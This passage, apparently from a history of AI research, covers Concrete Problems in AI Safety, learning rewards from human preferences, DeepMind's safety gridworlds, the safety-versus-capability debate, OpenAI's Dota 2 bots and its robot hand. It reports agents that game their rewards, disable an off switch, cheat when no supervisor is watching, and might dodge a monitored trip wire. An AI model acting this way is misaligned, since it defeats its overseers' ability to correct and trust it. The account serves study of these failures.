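The post refers readers to a longer treatment that had come out in June, the same month as the technical goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought this made it needlessly speculative, and chose five problems that researchers could already run experiments on. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

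- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking, another name for specification gaming: it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
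- Distributional shift: it takes habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that bad reward functions have general causes, in response to the objection that each is just one designer's mistake, which that designer should fix. One such cause is Goodhart's law, in which a measure goes along with success until somebody optimises it hard. For example, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. CoastRunners fits this pattern and supports the paper's argument, because OpenAI had reasonably but wrongly assumed that the boat's score would reflect its progress in the race.

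The paper lists about ten possible defences against reward hacking. One is to cap the reward. In the boat example above, capping the reward at each moment would not prevent the circling, because each target in the lagoon gives the normal amount. A cap of 300 on the total reward would leave the agent indifferent between circling and racing. Another defence is a trip wire, a loophole that researchers deliberately leave open and monitor so that they can stop an agent that uses it. Amodei and colleagues admit that a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

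For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a simple experiment. An agent should be able to learn Atari games from only a small number of direct reward signals if it also learned to predict the reward the rest of the time. Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the paper's six authors, were soon working on something close to this.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. The team included Shane Legg, who had said in 2011 that safety research would be shaky until people understood AGI better. The team removed the reward function from each task and had the agent learn a replacement from human judgements.

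Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards from a neural network called the reward predictor. The program picks pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that it's impossible to tell. The program then adjusts the reward predictor to fit the answers so far. People compare clips instead of scoring them because the team found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

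To turn a choice into a reward, the method adds up the predicted reward over each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. Training then reduces the loss, which is −ln P for the clip that the person actually chose. Choosing A here costs 0.31 and choosing B costs 1.31, so a surprising answer changes the predictor more. The team also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

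In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to backflip. The team had no obvious way to write a reward function for this, but with 900 comparisons they trained Hopper in less than an hour to flip, land upright and do it again. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

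For the main experiments, the team hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences about each task and asked them to pick the clip where "better things happen". On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with the real reward. Atari was harder. The team used the seven games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, blacked out the part of the screen that showed the score, and collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game. For reference, they ran the same method with an artificial judge that always chose the clip with more points, and ran standard training on the game's reward.

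With the artificial judge, the method matched or came close to normal training on Beam Rider and Pong. It reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human comparisons mostly worked as well as artificial ones or slightly worse. On Q*bert, the agent trained with human judges failed to pass the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, training with human judges worked better than training on the game's own reward. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by chance and so rarely scores, but people gave it credit for getting close. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so the small differences between games don't mean much.

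The cost was low. A person saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and the human work for an Atari game took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this work would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

The method could also go wrong in the way the boat had if people didn't keep judging the agent's behavior as it changed. In one test, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward predictor learned only part of what mattered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally kept repeating.

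The method may not have corrected the boat's behavior. Clark and Amodei had guessed that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough, but the 2017 paper doesn't test the method on CoastRunners. In the Atari experiments, contractors watched clips lasting 1.7 seconds and were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. Someone who saw the boat hit a target in such a clip might well approve, without knowing that it had been circling the same lagoon for a minute.

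### A second score that the agent cannot see

Anyone watching the CoastRunners agent could see that it had missed the point of the game, but its score showed nothing wrong. In November 2017, Leike, Legg and six others at DeepMind published a set of small environments that measured the difference between an agent's score and what its designers wanted. Each environment is a gridworld, a board of at most 10 × 10 squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent trains on a reward function R, while a performance function R*, which the agent never sees, measures what the designers want.

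The two functions differ in some of the environments, which Leike and colleagues call specification problems. They tested two recent learning methods on these environments: Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and A2C, which Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari.

| Environment | What the agent earns reward for | What the hidden measure checks | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Reaching a goal, past a square that stops it half the time | Its score only in runs where nothing stopped it | A2C pressed a button that disables the switch; Rainbow did not |
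| Side effects | Reaching a goal behind a box | Whether it can still move the box back | Both ignored this |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching a goal, with a penalty on one square only while a supervisor is present | The same, with the penalty always in force | Both crossed the square when the supervisor was absent |
| Boat race | Entering arrow squares clockwise | Progress around the track | Both went back and forth on an arrow |
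| Tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | Both put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato look watered |

The boat race is a small version of CoastRunners. The agent gains 3 points each time it enters an arrow square clockwise and loses 1 point every step. If it repeatedly backs off an arrow and returns to it, it gains a net 1 point every two steps, or 50 over a 100-step episode. Driving around the track properly earns the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer laps. Its hidden score for going back and forth is close to zero.

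In the absent supervisor gridworld, an agent gets more reward by cheating when nobody is watching. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the gridworlds, gives the values for its version. The safe route takes nine steps and earns a reward of 41. The short cut earns 47 when nobody is watching, but its hidden score is 17 because that score still includes the penalty of 30. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

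In the other four environments, R and R* are the same, and the challenge is to perform well under difficult conditions. In one, the agents learned to cross a lake of lava, and the researchers then moved its edge by one square. Average scores fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, and some agents ran straight into the lava. In another, agents learned to reach a goal on an island but stepped into the water more than a hundred times while learning, even though their observations included their distance from it.

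The specification problems are arguably unfair, because the agent is marked on something it can't see. Leike and colleagues accept that the failures were to be expected, since neither method had any means of dealing with the problems. The experiment therefore provided an easy-to-run test that later methods might pass, rather than a discovery that these agents misbehave. Researchers still use the test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same environments with agents built on language models.

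"AI Safety Gridworlds" argues that ordinary work on making agents more capable will solve some safety problems but not others. An agent that falls into lava loses reward, so training pushes it to do better, and anyone who wants a more capable agent also has a reason to fix the problem. An agent with a faulty reward function gains nothing by correcting it. Leike and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should probably give priority to problems of this second kind, which they call specification problems.

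### Safety research or capability research?

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting agents to learn from human preferences. The method might help with the concern that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from ours. It could also "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", because most useful tasks don't come with a score. OpenAI later applied the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. It used RLHF for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then for ChatGPT, which it released in 2022.

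This success led some safety researchers to ask whether the work had done more harm than good. When safety research speeds up AI progress as a side effect, they call the effect a capability externality. After ChatGPT came out, Dan Hendrycks, one of the critics, argued online with Christiano that the alignment team's work on InstructGPT had led to ChatGPT much sooner, which had made Google compete harder and drawn billions of dollars into attempts to build AGI.

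Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to aim openly for the smallest possible effect on general capabilities, and to measure that effect. He didn't trust people to judge case by case whether a gain in safety was worth speeding up capabilities, when they were under pressure from competitors and had their own reasons to want the work to go ahead. He thought there was plenty of safety work that didn't advance capabilities. For example, training an image classifier to resist inputs designed to fool it makes it slightly worse at ordinary images. If that training ever became the best way to improve ordinary accuracy, he thought capability researchers would rush to do it and safety researchers should move on to something else.

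Christiano replied that the size of the effect matters. He would rather have ten units of safety with one unit of added capability than one unit of safety with none. He guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored side effects on capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He also doubted that anyone could separate safety from capability. Companies hold back products because AI systems are unreliable and state falsehoods with confidence, so anything that fixes those faults in practice will help to sell AI. Hendrycks answered that making a product easier to sell speeds up the field much less than making AI more capable in general.

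Christiano also thought the excitement about ChatGPT came from the way OpenAI released it, free and open to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without publicity. Where safety-minded people had sped up AI development, he thought they had done so mainly by training GPT-3, a much larger language model, which they did deliberately and not as a by-product of safety work. But he was sympathetic to the critics' view that laboratories shouldn't build bigger models sooner in order to study their dangers.

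Altman had told an interviewer that capability research and alignment research were "almost the same thing". Christiano rejected this, writing that more capable systems may understand better what people want, but that weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so making them smarter sooner doesn't make anybody safer.

Neither man had much data. Christiano called his figure a rough guess, and it is an average over all safety research, so one method could have had a much larger effect. Hendrycks didn't estimate how much later ChatGPT would have come without the alignment team. Altman said in the same interview that the underlying model had been available to outside developers for about ten months before ChatGPT, and that he had expected one of them to build something like it. That suggests the release mattered more than the training method, as Christiano thought. But OpenAI had long forbidden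 developers to build most of the interesting kinds of chatbot, which may be why none of them did.

The 2017 preference paper would have failed Hendrycks's standard when it was published, because it presented a wider reach for reinforcement learning as a benefit. The gridworlds would have passed easily, because a test in which a boat moves back and forth on one square doesn't help anyone build a better product. But the gridworlds only detect the problem. As a general approach to solving it, Leike and colleagues suggested learning the reward from people, and they cited the preference paper as an example.

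## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots (2016–2019)

In 2017, while one group at OpenAI was teaching agents from human judgements, another group of about ten people was training a bot to win at the video game Dota 2. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained the choice of game in *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a Y Combinator interview in which Sam Altman also took part. The group went down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. League of Legends was at the top, but it didn't run on Linux and had no interface for outside programs. Dota 2 was the first game on the list without these problems.

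### A long game with hidden information

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and earns gold by killing creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march on the enemy base. Players spend gold on items that make their heroes stronger. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base.

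Chess and Go players see the whole board. A Dota team sees only the ground near its own heroes and buildings, so it has to guess where its opponents are and what they are planning. A match lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second, and a bot that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 moves, many of which have no visible effect until much later. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the game with chess and Go:

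| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in a game | 80 | 150 | 20,000 |
| Choices at each move | 35 | 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Numbers that describe the position | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |

The number of choices depends on how one counts. OpenAI (2018) had earlier put the average number of valid actions at about 1,000, still four times as many as in Go. Valve, the game's publisher, also updated the rules about every two weeks.

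### The one-on-one bot of 2017

The team began with the one-on-one version of the game, which some tournaments include. Rafal Jozefowicz spent about three months writing a bot by hand. He had played Dota only three or four times but had watched more than a thousand hours of it, and Brockman thought his bot was the best scripted Dota bot in the world. Then Jakub Pachocki tried reinforcement learning, and after a week or two his bot was beating the scripted one.

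The learning bot could beat other programs by March 2017, but people confused it. The team responded with a form of domain randomisation, varying the heroes' health, speed and starting level from game to game, and the bot began to beat people too. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a timeline of its progress. In early June it beat a tester who was better than only 15% of players. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional. A month later it played some of the world's best players at The International, the game's biggest tournament, in Seattle.

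On Monday of that week, a professional player named Pajkatt lost two games to the bot, then won the third after buying a magic wand early. The wand stores charges and restores health. The bot was good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an opponent who bought a wand early. The team added early wand purchases to the bot's training games, and the bot learned to handle them.

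On the Wednesday, three hours before a match with a top player called Arteezy, a new version of the bot seemed broken because it kept taking needless damage at the start of games. The team's semi-professional tester played it to show how easy it was to kill, but lost five times before he worked out how to beat it. The bot had learned to look weak early on, which drew its training opponents into attacking when they shouldn't. The team used Monday's bot for the opening of the first games against Arteezy and switched to the new one after that. A few more hours of self-play fixed the problem, since baiting stops working once opponents learn to punish it.

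Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the team, said that the bot had seemed to be playing with people's emotions but was not actually doing so. It had no model of human psychology and had learned behavior that won games against copies of itself. Still, it had learned a misleading tactic that nobody had directly rewarded, and its developers at first thought the tactic was a fault.

On Friday 11 August the bot beat Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, by two games to none on stage. OpenAI then set up about 50 computers and let other players try to beat it by any means. Over more than 1,000 games, they found several ways to win. Some players lured dozens of creeps into chasing them in circles until the bot's tower fell. Others bought items that made them faster than the bot, killed it early and used the head start to kill it a second time. A few very skilled players killed it in the opening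 moments with a quick series of accurate attacks. By November, one professional who had played the bot hundreds of times was winning 20% to 30% of his games without tricks.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI presented OpenAI Five in June 2018. It played the full game with a team of five heroes, each controlled by a copy of the same neural network. The core of the network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information forward from one step to the next. A Dota bot needs some memory because an enemy who walks out of sight is still on the map. Each copy kept its own memory and could not send messages to the others.

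The network received a list of numbers rather than images of the screen. The numbers described what a human player could find out, such as the health and position of every visible unit. Rendering images for every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy, so the bot did not learn every part of the game.

OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Under Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari agent, the network estimates the return for each action. Under PPO it gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The network also predicts how well the game will go, and the advantage, A, measures how much better or worse things went than predicted. For each action, the program tries to increase

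min(ratio × A, clip(ratio) × A)

The ratio is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps it within a fixed range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a hero retreated when the network gave retreating a probability of 10%, and it worked out well, with A = 2. Raising the probability to 12% gives 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Raising it to 15% also gives 2.4, because the ratio of 1.5 is clipped to 1.2, so those games provide no reason to go past 12%. This makes it harder for a few lucky games to overturn what the network has already learned.

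The bots played 80% of their games against the latest version of themselves and 20% against older versions, which guards against the circling described earlier with rock-paper-scissors. OpenAI also had to give enough weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.998, a reward loses half its value after 346 steps, or 46 seconds. In Dota, the benefit of giving up gold to help destroy a tower can take much longer to arrive. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997 during training, which lengthened this half-life to about five minutes.

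Rewarding only wins would give the network very little information about which of its 20,000 moves had helped. When OpenAI tried this on the one-on-one game, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and reached only semi-professional level. OpenAI therefore added rewards for gold, kills and other measures that players use to judge how they are doing. These could have taught the bots to pursue something other than winning, as the points for targets had in CoastRunners. For example, both teams might have learned to leave each other alone and collect gold. OpenAI prevented that by subtracting the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that if every hero on both sides collects 500 gold, each gets 500 − 500 = 0.

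A setting called "team spirit", written here as τ, controlled how far each hero shared its teammates' rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose a hero loses 2 points by sacrificing itself to save a teammate, who then gains 6. The team gains 4 points, an average of 0.8 for each of its five heroes. The hero's reward is −2 when τ is 0, so it learns not to make the sacrifice, but 0.8 when τ is 1, so it learns to make it. The reward is zero when τ is about 0.71. OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training.

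OpenAI could check whether these rewards were working because it rated its bots by their wins and displayed the rating on a wall. A bot that earned plenty of reward but kept losing would have stood out quickly. The boat's designers had no such separate check until they watched the boat, and few tasks outside games have a clear winner. The rating still didn't expose every mistake. OpenAI found that a bug had been giving the bots a large penalty for reaching level 25, an ordinary step in a hero's progress, even though they had been beating good amateurs.

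### From amateurs to the world champions

OpenAI Five lost to professionals at The International in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI said no AI system had beaten the world champions of an e-sport before. The match was more restricted than the game in which OG had won their title, with only 17 of the 117 heroes available and a few items removed. The bots also received all the available information at once, while a human has to click around the map to find it. They reacted in 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 or so typical of a person.

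Winning two games against experts shows little about how a system handles opponents who play in unusual ways. OpenAI knew this from the one-on-one bot, and from 18 to 21 April it let anyone on the internet play against Five to see whether people could find a reliable way to win. This was the closest the project came to a safety experiment. Berner and colleagues justified it by noting that machine learning systems often behave badly in unexpected situations.

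Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%). Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. This record is good evidence that Five was harder to exploit than its predecessor, although the public had only four days to look for weaknesses.

### More computing kept working

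Reinforcement learning researchers, including OpenAI's own, had believed that games this long would need new kinds of algorithm, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a long task into smaller ones. When Five began to beat amateurs, OpenAI wrote that it had done so "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". OpenAI had run an existing method on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, and the bots played 180 years' worth of Dota a day. After the win over OG, OpenAI (2019) wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

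Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Elon Musk show this belief taking hold. In February 2016 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large clusters of computers were worth having but "play a less important role". By June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He reported that each Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 cores, and that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. In July he wrote that if computers were too slow, no amount of cleverness would produce AGI. Besides Dota, he cited recent results from Google and Facebook as evidence.

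In May 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", an analysis which found that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every few months since 2012. Berner and colleagues measured OpenAI Five by the same method, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. Five had used about 770 of these by the time it played OG, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations. This is an undercount, because it covers only the GPUs that updated the network, which made up about 30% of the cost of the run. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the bots' moves. The method also leaves out failed experiments.

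Brockman described the discovery in court in 2026. According to Lopatto and Lawler's (2026) live coverage of the trial for The Verge, he said that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores, and that every week after that the team had twice as many cores and the bot got twice as good. They kept expecting the effect to peter out, "but it never did".

Documents from the time support the main part of Brockman's memory, but not the neat doubling. In August 2017 OpenAI wrote that improvements to the one-on-one bot had come from every part of the system, including new features and better algorithms. But in November Sidor said that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve, and that only a few person-weeks had gone into machine learning science.

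OpenAI attributed its win over OG, after the losses of 2018, to eight times more training. But the team had also enlarged the network at the end of August 2018, from 44 million to 157 million weights, and had later given it new information and new actions. It made these changes without restarting training, using a procedure it called surgery. For instance, when it added units to a layer, it first multiplied their outputs by zero so that the larger network played exactly as before. The network then learned to use the new units through further training.

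After the match, the team trained a second agent from scratch on the final design. It used about a fifth as much computing as the original and won over 98% of its games against it. The team also found that updating the network on batches eight times larger made early training only about 2.5 times faster, and that training on games just a few minutes old slowed learning considerably. They had tried to teach the bots to play 25 heroes, but by the match with OG those bots had reached only the level of a good amateur.

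The project showed that an existing method could go much further than its users had thought if they had the computers and engineering skill to run it, though not that scale was all that mattered. The method also needed a simulator, because OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota by the end. OpenAI used the same system to train its robot hand in simulation.

### How OpenAI described the project

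OpenAI presented the 2017 win as a step towards systems that "accomplish well-defined goals in messy, complicated situations involving real humans". Musk wrote on Twitter that Dota was "vastly more complex" than chess and Go, a description that fit the five-player game better than the match OpenAI's bot had won. Morris (2017) remarked in *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer* that it might seem odd for Musk to sponsor AI development when he had been so vocal about its threat. Morris explained this by saying that OpenAI wanted to build "safe" AI and influence the conditions in which people created it, which is the argument that careful people should build AI before others do.

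In the interview that November, Altman asked what people should be working on "if we're trying to make it come faster", and nobody questioned that aim. Brockman did mention ethical issues to work through. He also gave a reason to think the project was useful in itself. He said that everyone would one day deal with very advanced AI, but people had poor intuitions about how such systems operate and where they fail. Dota gave them a "very low stakes" first encounter with one.

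Brockman's reason has some merit. Professionals learned the bot's habits and weaknesses, and the public matches gave OpenAI information it could not have got from self-play. But his reason covers only what people learn from playing the bot, not what OpenAI learned from building it, which included a lesson about scale that applied far beyond the game.

OpenAI's June 2018 announcement discussed real-world uses of the technology but no risks. In 2019 OpenAI reported that Five could play with human teammates even though it had trained only with copies of itself. One of those teammates, a Dota commentator called Sheever, said it had felt nice when a bot gave its life for her. OpenAI took how easily the bots switched to human teammates as a reason to hope that future AI could be "very beneficial for humans given active development effort". This is weak evidence, because the bots pursued the same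 goal whoever was on their team, and the game already gave their human teammates that goal.

### The link to the for-profit company

The Dota project made OpenAI's need for computers obvious, which reopened the question of its legal form that Musk had raised before the launch. In July 2017, when OpenAI had 55 employees, Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The equipment would cost up to $12m, and running it over the next year would cost $5m to $6m. He thought the hardware for AGI would eventually cost less than $10bn.

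On 13 July Brockman met Musk and sent notes of the meeting to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. The two men had agreed to unveil the Dota bot around The International. Musk had told Brockman to do what they needed to do about GPUs. They had then discussed OpenAI's structure, and Musk had said that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later, Brockman proposed a for-profit company for AI research and hardware, to start in 2018.

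The bot beat Dendi on 11 August. That night Musk wrote to the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." OpenAI presents the email as the start of the negotiations over a for-profit, but it published the message with the opening blacked out, and Musk does not name the step in the rest. A negotiation did follow, and Brockman testified that Altman proposed that month to split the equity equally between himself, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, and that Musk refused. The win seems to have turned a month-old discussion into a negotiation over terms.

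Miller (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk supported the change to a for-profit, especially after OpenAI drew attention by beating the world champions at Dota. That must mean the match against Dendi, since Musk left in February 2018, more than a year before the win over OG. Altman's testimony was more about control. *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Altman was "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for complete control of the new company. When the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, he said something about passing it to his children.

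OpenAI also says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares and stopped his funding during the talks, and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime. The other founders would not give one person absolute control. In March 2019, a month before the match with OG, OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns.

Musk, by contrast, told the court he had given OpenAI "free funding to create a startup", believing it was a non-profit working for the good of humanity, as Delouya and colleagues report. His payments totalled $38m. He said he had left the board to concentrate on his other companies, but OpenAI's lawyer suggested he had left because he could not take control.

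According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that PC Gamer describes, Musk also helped the Dota project in 2017 by phoning Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI cheaper computing for it. The lawyers had an interest in showing how much OpenAI owed Musk. PC Gamer attributes OpenAI Five's computing to that deal, but Berner and colleagues say that the system ran on the cloud service of Google, the company Musk had backed OpenAI to counterbalance.

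The court never decided which account of the founders' 2017 agreement was correct, because Musk's claims failed on the ground that he had brought them too late. He had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, before a judge and a jury that NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes as advisory. The emails are better evidence than the testimony, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish in its own defence.

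### Why the code stayed private

In November 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". In January 2016, Sutskever made a broader case for secrecy in an email that Fortune (2024) quotes. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

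OpenAI did not release the code for the 2017 bot. Five days after the match, it explained that it was "not ready to talk about agent internals" because the team was busy with the five-player game. According to Lopatto and Lawler, Brockman said in court that DeepMind was working on something similar with a different game but "had nothing" yet, and that this contributed to the decision not to open-source the technology. The other game was presumably StarCraft II.

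His testimony is a recollection, and Lopatto and Lawler paraphrase most of it. But it was an unflattering thing for OpenAI's president to say, and it fits what Sutskever wrote at the time about needing the best results every year. The rule in Altman's email would not have kept the bot private, because a bot that could play only Dota was no threat to humanity. OpenAI withheld its work to protect a lead over the laboratory whose power had worried OpenAI's founders. It described the system in detail in December 2019, after the bot had beaten OG and retired from competition.

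### Influence or a race

The best case for the project is that a laboratory needs results before people will listen to it. In February 2016, Musk told Sutskever that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for real", so that talented people would take notice. The Dota bots took longer, but they had the effect he wanted. Although the bots themselves made nobody safer, the attention, recruits and money that followed were good for safety if OpenAI was the careful group that ought to build AGI first.

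Sutskever's emails show how little this argument required of the work itself. In July 2017 he wrote that "to be in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI needed the best AI results each year, many more GPUs, more staff, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A company with no interest in safety could have used the same list. His update that week did include some safety research, on a defence against images designed to fool a classifier. He expected to solve that problem completely by the end of August, but it remains unsolved.

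Critics can also point to what others learned from the results. OpenAI withheld its code but announced something more valuable, the finding that existing methods improved with more computing, which anyone who could afford the computing could act on. It is hard to say how much difference this made. Google already had far more computing than OpenAI, by Sutskever's estimate, and DeepMind trained its StarCraft agent at a similar scale during the same period. Both would probably have learned this without OpenAI. Smaller companies and investors may have learned it sooner because of Dota, but the emails and testimony don't show whether they did.

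The effect on OpenAI is much clearer. A laboratory that believes progress depends on computing needs a great deal of money, and the people who provide it usually want a return or some control. The other founders refused Musk's terms, giving up a rich backer to keep one man from controlling AGI, which counts in their favour. They still needed the money, and in December 2018 Musk told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". They raised it through a company with investors, which exposed OpenAI to the commercial pressure that a non-profit was supposed to avoid. OpenAI's 2018 Charter was partly an attempt to limit that pressure.

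On balance, the project contributed more to the AI race than to safety. It helped OpenAI's founders build the counterweight to DeepMind that they wanted, but it also contributed to the quarrel that led Musk to leave. Brockman testified that Musk said on leaving that he would start a competing AGI effort inside Tesla. In 2023, Musk founded another AI company, xAI.

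## OpenAI's robot hand (2016–2021)

While one team at OpenAI trained bots for Dota 2, another used the same training code for a robot hand, which could break. OpenAI had named a household robot among its goals in 2016, but from May 2017 its robotics team worked on the narrower goal of getting a human-like hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the team managed this in simulation within two months. Doing it with a real hand took more than two years longer.

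The team bought its hand, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, from a British manufacturer. The hand has five fingers, and twenty motors move its joints by pulling on tendons. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because so many joints were hard to control at once.

### Turning a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues started with a plain block. The hand held the block in its palm and had to turn it to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation. It then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

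About twelve times a second, the controller received the positions of the fingertips and the block and chose a small movement for each joint. A ring of tracking cameras located the fingertips. The same cameras could track markers on the block, or a second neural network could estimate the block's position from three ordinary cameras. The team did not use the touch sensors in the fingertips because their readings also changed with temperature and air pressure, effects that would have been hard to simulate.

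The controller learned by PPO, the method behind the Dota bots, and its reward at each step was

r = d(before) − d(after)

where d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. Turning the block from 1.0 radians away to 0.9 earned 0.1, and letting it slip back cost 0.1. Reaching the target earned another 5, and dropping the block cost 20. Unlike the gridworld boat, the hand gained practically nothing by going back and forth, because each turn away from the target cancelled a turn towards it.

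The simulator was a rough copy of the real hand. It applied forces straight to the joints, without tendons, and treated soft surfaces as rigid. The team therefore used domain randomisation. In each training episode the program changed the block's dimensions by up to 5%, the friction by up to 30% and the masses by up to half. It also added delays and small random pushes, and briefly hid tracking markers.

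Learning to cope with all this took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years in the unvaried simulation. On OpenAI's computers that meant 50 hours instead of 1.5. The team then ran ten trials on the real hand with each version of the controller:

| Training | Median number of targets in a row |
|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 |
| All randomisations, ordinary cameras only for the block | 11.5 |
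| All randomisations, controller without memory | 3.5 |
| No variation in physics | 2 |
| No added delays, pushes and similar effects | 2 |
| No randomisations | 0 |

Even the best of these, which had a median of 50 in the simulator, lost most of its skill on the real hand. Locking the wrist joint raised the median there to 28.5, because the hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist.

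Like the Dota bots, the controller had an LSTM, which gave it a memory. This helped because it could judge from its first few movements how the block behaved and adjust, instead of acting in the same way whether the block was heavy or light. After five seconds, the team could correctly tell from the contents of the memory 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average, though nobody had trained the network to record size.

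"I was kind of amazed," the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*. But the hand's skill was narrow. It could rotate a ball only a few times, and a block sometimes caught in a screw hole missing from the simulator.

### Widening the simulation automatically

The method's main weakness was that people had to choose every range manually. If they varied the physics too little, the controller failed on the real hand, and if they varied it too much, it learned slowly or not at all. Their choices also went out of date. When Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues reran the 2018 controller on their current equipment for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), its median fell from 13 to 2. They had since modified the hand, which they thought was probably part of the reason.

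Their solution was automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which starts with a single simulated world and adds variety as the controller improves. The size of the Rubik's Cube shows how it works. A number λ sets the size:

width = 57 mm × exp(0.15 × λ)

1. At first λ can only be 0, so every cube is 57 mm wide.
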